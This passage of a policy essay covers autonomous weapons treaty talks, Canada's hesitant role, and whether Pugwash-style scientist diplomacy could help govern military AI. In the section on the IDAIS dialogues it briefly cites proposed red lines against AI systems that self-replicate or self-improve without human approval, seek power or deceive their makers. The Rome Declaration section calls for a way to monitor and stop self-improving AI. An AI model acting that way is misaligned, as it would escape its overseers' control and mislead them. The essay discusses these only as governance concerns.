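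Martin makes the related argument that Canada should sign up because the rolling text already matches what Canada says it wants. He is right, which makes Ottawa's hesitation harder to explain. It also means that Canada could back the text without carrying out the instruction to Champagne in the 2019 letter.

### The case against a treaty

Several governments in the expert group still hold Canada's original view that existing law is sufficient, and would rather clarify how it applies. Leah West, a national security lawyer, defends a version of this view. She argues that people who give a machine the freedom to attack are responsible for what it does, even if they don't understand the system, just as they are responsible when they approve a strike based on information they know is flimsy. She adds that militaries already use automation without controversy where everyone in range is a combatant.

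Martin replies that the International Committee of the Red Cross and a growning number of lawyers think existing law is not enough. They argue that specific rules are necessary because weapons with little or no human supervision cannot always distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm proportionate and take precautions in attack. A skeptic could accept all of that and conclude that using such weapons is already illegal.

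The expert group's debates provide a better answer. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross maintain that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control, while the United States considers such control useful guidance and not a legal requirement. If governments disagree about something so basic, existing law is not clear enough on its own. West's argument works well for a commander who uses a system he knows to be unreliable, but less well for one who had good reason to trust a system that then failed. She herself expects an international agreement eventually, though "probably something catastrophic" will have to happen first.

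The definitions are a more practical problem. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on the word "lethal". Most other states want to delete it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and the word might exempt machines that only injure people or destroy property. States also disagree about what a machine must do by itself to count as an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore say it must identify, select and engage a target, and worry that a looser test would include guided missiles. Most others, including Britain, reply that selecting a target includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues see national interests behind these technical disputes, since each government wants its own weapons left out.

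Martin answers that the rolling text is the most developed framework so far and that Canada is well placed to shape it. That seems fair, because governments usually settle definitions by negotiating, and a government that waits for agreed definitions before negotiating may never start. Two tiers also make a broad definition less restrictive, because a guided missile that fell under the treaty would face some requirements, but its owner could keep it.

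The hardest objection to answer is that other countries are arming. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites a January 2026 Pentagon memo that ordered officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI, including its use in "kill chain execution". The Chinese military is prototyping systems that identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Of the 85 countries that met in Spain in February 2026 to discuss responsible military AI, only 35 signed the final declaration, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. Daniel Araya, a researcher at a Canadian think tank, told Reevely that the automation of war was inevitable, but he still thought Canada should mediate talks on limits because he saw no alternative.

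Martin draws the opposite lesson from the arms race. In his view, the time for rules is running out because armies have arguably already used AI targeting or autonomous weapons with very little supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. The United Nations and the Red Cross, however, had not confirmed any battlefield use as of August 2026, according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Their leaders warned that month that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting people on their own, and called for prohibitions and restrictions, though not a blanket ban. All this shows that the matter is urgent, but not that a treaty would restrain the United States, China or Russia, which is the weakest part of Martin's case.

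The part of the objection about allies is weaker than it sounds. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, without specifying whether the result should be legally binding. Seventeen of them were NATO members, including France, Germany, Italy and Norway. Canada did not join the 42. It could have done so without breaking with NATO, though it would have taken a different position from the United States.

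### How the talks ended

By March 2026 more than 70 states, over half the members of the convention, supported the position. Canada had probably still not joined them, because otherwise Martin would have had little reason to write his brief. In September the expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, considered the final report heavily watered down.

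Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama soon suggested 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a deadline of 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, took the vote as evidence of broad support for controls.

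The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Their number did not matter much under the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text was weakened. On Thursday evening the delegates were still considering a "protocol", with weaker alternatives in brackets. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still committed states to "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both,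 and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the glass was half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

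The 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and the new one is to write the instrument itself. This is a small step forward, because nobody has settled whether the instrument will be binding and any one state can still block it.

Canada's role is unclear. It was not one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in October, and Løvold's account of the final days does not mention Canada. It is not known whether Canada was among the 98, and there is no evidence that it led or obstructed the effort.

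Supporters of a treaty may now turn to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Paul Hannon, who ran Mines Action Canada at the time of the researchers' letter, commented under Løvold's article that the remaining routes to a treaty "do not lead through the CCW". Going outside the CCW would be a harder choice for Ottawa, because Canada would probably have to join a treaty that the United States rejects, as it did with landmines. In the CCW, Canada can support negotiations knowing that nothing will pass without American consent.

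### Did campaigners cause the 2019 instruction?

Only fairly specific evidence could show that the pressure mattered. A briefing note to the prime minister's office that cited the researchers' letter would be good evidence, and so would the recollections of whoever drafted Champagne's mandate. Records of meetings between campaigners and the drafters in 2019 would also help. No such evidence has appeared in what Project Ploughshares and Mines Action Canada published about the letter and the mandate.

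The evidence that the pressure mattered is limited to the order of events and the similarity between the researchers' request and the government's later instruction. The researchers asked Trudeau to support a ban, and 25 months later his government told a minister to advance one. But they had asked him to announce his support at the Geneva meeting held the same month as their request, and Canada kept its old position for another two years. The instruction came after the October 2019 election, when a new minister had just taken over foreign affairs, so the change of minister or the party's election promises might explain the timing as well as any letter could.

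The mandate letter's wording does not show whether the pressure mattered either. The researchers wrote of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while the letter has "fully autonomous weapons systems". The letter's phrase is closer to the joint paper that the Canadian Pugwash Group signed in 2018, but it was common throughout the campaign and appears in the steering committee's list of members that year, so it could have come from elsewhere.

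Project Ploughshares offered a different explanation in 2020, though it had good reason to claim a victory. It argued that countries that considered existing law sufficient had begun to waver because advances in AI were clearly raising new problems. The two explanations are compatible, since ministers may have learned about those advances from researchers like Bengio and Hinton. But neither explains why Ottawa then lost interest while AI kept advancing and the campaign continued. The most likely explanation is that the campaign helped get a sentence into a letter but could not get the government to act on it. It is hard to see who else would have asked for a sentence so specific.

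The public evidence does not connect the Canadian Pugwash Group to the 2019 instruction. Between the researchers' letter and the mandate letter, the group's only published request on the subject was the paragraph in the 2018 joint paper. Its known links are through other organisations: Project Ploughshares signed the same paper, and the international Pugwash Conferences had a seat on the coalition's steering committee. The group also has former ambassadors who know how to reach a minister, and a private conversation would leave no public record. Crediting the group with the instruction would require evidence that such a conversation took place.

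## Can the Pugwash way of working help govern AI?

The Pugwash way of working could help govern some military uses of AI, especially in nuclear forces, if governments already have a reason to want limits. It suits AI in general less well, because companies hold much of the knowledge and software is hard to inspect. Its Cold War record is also less certain than its admirers suggest. Even in the best-documented case, there is a roughly even chance that the scientists made the difference.

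### How the method works

The Pugwash method is unofficial, or Track II, diplomacy. Organisers invite experts from rival states who understand the technology and know people in power at home. As at Thinkers Lodge in 1957, the experts speak for themselves, in private and over meals. This makes it easier to admit a doubt or try out an idea that their governments reject. Much of the talk is technical, since people from hostile countries find it easier to agree on what an instrument can detect than on who started the arms race. Afterwards, the experts tell officials at home what they have learned.

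At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, for example, American and Soviet scientists discussed how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. They came up with the "black box", a sealed container of instruments that would monitor tremors remotely, according to Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025). The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, concluded from a literature review that historians associate Pugwash with this treaty in particular.

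Yet the treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, partly because governments doubted that seismologists could detect them reliably. The black boxes, Pugwash's best-known technical idea, were meant for underground tests, so they were not part of the treaty.

### The 1972 missile treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better test of the method, because the political scientist Matthew Evangelista has used Soviet archives to study Pugwash's part in it. Rani checks his argument step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, later reduced to one, and lasted until the Americans withdrew in 2002.

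American scientists had come to think that missile defences were dangerous for two reasons. A rival could overwhelm them cheaply by building more warheads, which is also the Canadian group's argument against Golden Dome. Defences would also tempt each side to strike first in a crisis, because whoever did so would need to stop only a weakened retaliation. The Americans made this case to Soviet scientists at Pugwash and in smaller meetings that grew out of it.

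There is good evidence that informal meetings persuaded at least one important person, the head of the Soviet delegation. He seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who knew him credited the meetings held in between. He could have read the American arguments in journals, but those were about American interests, and he could not have raised objections and heard replies. When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss such things.

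What happened next is much harder to establish. Soviet Pugwash scientists had connections to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and his prime minister, but there is hardly any record of what the scientists told either man. Soviet leaders did notice when two members of their delegation disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference. The leaders later used the scientists' reasoning in negotiations, though perhaps only because Americans would understand it.

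They might also have signed anyway. Brezhnev wanted an arms control success, and he could have heard the same arguments from American officials. If his advisers had all concluded that missile defence would not work, he gave up very little by signing, but if some of them still believed in it, the scientists' warnings were probably crucial. Rani considers these two possibilities about equally likely, which seems fair, but she also calls the case a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy. One reader of her study pointed out that these two judgements are hard to reconcile.

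Pugwash's supporters usually claim much more. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from its proposals, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Evangelista notes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support. Lodovica Clavarino, a historian in the same forum, thought Pugwash's effect on governments was probably the hardest question about it. The national studies she was reviewing largely left the question alone, which she thought was perhaps wise.

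### Rome, July 2026

The international movement held a one-day workshop on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome on 13 July 2026. The 20 participants came from computer science, physics, law, geopolitics and industry. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) does not give their countries, so it is unclear how far the meeting brought together people from rival countries. The paper presents a range of views, not a consensus.

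Like Peggy Mason in 2023, participants thought that a human presence was not enough, since an AI system may already have chosen which options to offer. Real control would require time, independent assessments and the authority to say no. They also doubted that faster analysis would give leaders more time in a crisis, because someone would have to check the results. Their practical suggestions included:

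- stronger authentication of orders and information
- technical interlocks, which physically prevent certain actions
- restrictions on software updates that nobody announces
- agreements not to attack nuclear command systems

The Pugwash method is meant to produce this sort of detail. A working group at the movement's 2017 conference in Kazakhstan had agreed that "autonomous killing systems should be banned" but offered little on how to do it. In their report *Emerging New Technologies and Security Issues*, Harrington and Heilmann (2017) recommended bringing more scientists and engineers into such discussions.

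The day after the workshop, a much larger gathering began at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Pugwash was one of the organising partners, and its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, gave a keynote comparing the moment to the dawn of the nuclear age. More than 200 people took part, including 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). Experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended too. On 16 July the participants issued the Rome Declaration, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which has six principles:

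1. **The arms race.** Governments, companies and researchers should share the benefits of AI and hold back its most destabilising uses.
2. **Development.** Companies should publish the principles their models follow and accept liability when the models break them. Nobody should let AI improve itself fully automatically without a way to monitor and stop it.
3. **Use.** No automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A treaty should forbid the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and nuclear states should check their forces for weaknesses that AI could exploit.
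4. **Governance.** Governments and companies should create the means to slow the most advanced AI development together, including verification and outside evaluations.
5. **Leadership.** Young people everywhere should have the education and the opportunity to work on these dangers.
6. **Disarmament.** Nuclear states should stop expanding their arsenals, lower alert levels and negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons on an agreed timetable.

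The word "reckless" is a problem, because every nuclear state will consider its own use of AI careful. The declaration also doesn't mention autonomous weapons, although speakers discussed them, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. It calls for a slowdown in frontier AI development whatever the application, whereas the report of the workshop three days earlier favoured rules for weapons and other dangerous applications over rules for all AI development. Pugwash helped organise both meetings and has not said which approach it prefers.

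Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports this appeal alongside the declaration, but there is no evidence that the declaration led to it. She also quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point whose value would depend on what followed.

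### Proposals for a Pugwash for AI

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the US State Department, and Fadi Chehadé, who used to run the body that coordinates internet addresses, had already called for a new Pugwash movement for AI in *AI's Pugwash Moment* in 2023. They borrowed the idea of eminent people answering a summons, but they wanted philosophers and humanitarians as well as scientists. They also wanted the movement to connect existing initiatives, because so many sets of AI principles already existed. Their actual model was the internet, which many self-governing networks run together. They hardly mentioned private talks between rivals, and they ended by asking who would step up.

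Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) stay much closer to the original. Their October research report, *International AI safety dialogues*, uses the Cold War Pugwash conferences as its main precedent for meetings between American and Chinese AI experts. They recommend that participants speak only for themselves, not disclose who said what, socialise and concentrate on technical questions. They also advise organisers to find non-partisan funders, to avoid the trouble that Cyrus Eaton's money caused Pugwash.

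Unlike Pugwash, they suggest avoiding military applications, since talk of national security encourages people to think about beating the other side. They focus instead on accidents with very powerful AI, which would hurt everyone. That may be sensible, but it means the closest copy of the Pugwash method leaves out the kind of subject Pugwash was created to discuss.

One of the three, Fynn Heide, now heads the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in the same month the report appeared. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels presents the series as a successor to Pugwash, but he is not a neutral observer because he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting.

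The dialogues have produced several joint statements. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers or help build weapons of mass destruction. They presented the red lines the next day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In Venice later that year, they asked for an international body to coordinate safety rules and for research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

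The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, was about attacks. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), participants warned that people with little technical skill would have some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Five meetings in under three years is a respectable pace, and Chinese and Western scientists have signed the same fairly specific texts. But there is no public evidence that the dialogues have changed a decision in Washington or Beijing.

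For military AI, the nearest equivalent to Pugwash may be a less famous series of unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two groups met in neutral countries over five years to discuss AI in national security, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

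A Soviet scientist in the 1960s had to persuade a handful of political leaders, but AI researchers also have to persuade the companies that build the most advanced systems. Governments increasingly depend on these companies, and participants in the Rome workshop thought the companies even influence which limits seem realistic.

Organisers can invite company staff, as the laureates' assembly did, but an employee has less freedom than a professor to speak as an individual. A frank conversation about how a model works could reveal valuable secrets to a competitor. Guest and colleagues recommend rules against sharing such details, and think the added risk is small because researchers can already publish what they know. That argument applies less to researchers whose employers forbid them to publish.

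Software is also harder to verify than missiles. Missile defence sites are large and fixed, so countries can count them from satellite images. The navy's Phalanx gun looks the same in manual and automatic mode, and a software update could change a weapon's behaviour the day after an inspection. The scientists in Venice hoped for new forms of verification, such as independent audits, records kept by software and mechanisms built into AI chips. Guest and colleagues suggest that governments track large clusters of chips.

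These ideas might work for training the most powerful models, which takes huge numbers of chips in one place. They would do little about a drone that runs a small model on a single chip, and nobody has yet invented a convincing black box for autonomous weapons.

The workshop concluded that governments should agree on basic norms early, even if they cannot verify compliance. That is reasonable for the rule that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, since every government has its own reasons to obey it. It is riskier when a government could gain by cheating. For example, the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections.

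Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian uses, though AI has more. Several early Pugwash scientists strongly supported the civilian uses of nuclear technology. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI, because the same image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or find targets, whereas a power station does not look like a bomb. Pugwash's report therefore predicts several layers of rules for particular uses rather than one treaty. Small meetings of experts might suit this approach, because they can take one narrow question at a time.

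### Who the scientists work for

Gardels hopes that "disinterested scientists" will counterbalance companies racing ahead. Bertrand Russell had a similar hope about physicists, but AI researchers have a good deal to gain from the race. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) reports that big technology companies contribute about a quarter of the papers at academic AI conferences. The potential value of the US defence department's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to about $4.3 billion in 2023. Canada plans to increase defence-related research by 85 per cent, with AI as a key sector.

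The Cold War scientists were not independent either. John Krige, a historian of science in the Evangelista and colleagues forum, gives the example of Jerome Wiesner, a presidential science adviser who attended Pugwash meetings. Nobody needed to tell Wiesner what to say, because he already shared the US government's views. Krige thinks Pugwash mattered because it brought scientists together with people close to power.

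That creates a dilemma for AI researchers who feel responsible for how armies use their work. Volokhova, who spoke at the Canadian group's 2024 conference, and her co-author urge them to refuse military money where they can, organise with colleagues and support campaigns such as Stop Killer Robots. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Pugwash as an example and recommends that researchers develop verification tools and learn how arms control experts think. Both are ways of taking responsibility, but a researcher who refuses all military contact will find it hard to play the part Soviet scientists played with Brezhnev, and one who accepts it will be easier to dismiss as an interested party.

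### Trust between American and Chinese scientists

Building trust is the part of the Pugwash method that transfers best to AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Tobin, a journalist, that Washington and Beijing each fear the other will "zoom ahead" if they slow down for safety. Some knowledge is still safe to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* compares AI safety to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety because it gives neither much of an advantage. Nobody wants false alarms in nuclear warning systems, so the comparison holds for work on preventing them, but it fails for targeting software, where a better system is an advantage.

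Meetings may also add less than they did in 1957. American and Chinese AI researchers can read each other's papers, and in May 2026 China announced an official dialogue with the United States on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Officials were due to meet that September. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, found that such official channels last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Unofficial meetings are therefore most useful on questions that officials avoid, including many about military AI.

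### Can governments use the meetings, or ignore them?

Governments tried to use Pugwash. The Soviet government hoped to spread propaganda through it. According to the historian Gordon Barrett, the Chinese Communist Party chose delegates for their politics, told them what to say and questioned them afterwards. He thinks the aim was partly to hide China's nuclear ambitions. Krige objects that Barrett has no evidence that other participants were fooled, and adds that Western delegations also served national strategies.

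One advantage of government control was that governments paid attention. Rani argues that by monitoring its delegates, the Soviet government learned of the ideas they heard, possibly through a KGB agent who attended. Likewise, a Chinese AI scientist with official connections may speak less freely but be better able to pass a message to the government. Guest and colleagues accept this and would not exclude such people.

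Participants also risk attacks at home. American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, and Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided it for fear of the same accusation. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people from other countries, which would make a meeting look less like a private deal between Americans and Chinese. Canadians could usefully do this.

The complaint that such meetings achieve nothing is harder to answer. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), the presenter said he had heard scepticism about them inside and outside government. Rani replies that a few great successes may justify many meetings that lead nowhere. An arms control researcher commented that she had picked a famous success, which is weak evidence of the usual result. Rani agreed, and said she wanted to know how much such meetings can achieve at their best.

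Her study also suggests that they work when leaders are already interested in an agreement, as Soviet leaders were when the scientists' advice reached them. Russia and the United States currently show no such interest in an agreement on autonomous weapons; they spent November 2026 weakening the UN text. Nuclear command is more promising because Washington has already committed to human control there. American and Chinese experts could start by working out how much time and independent information a leader would need to overrule an AI system.
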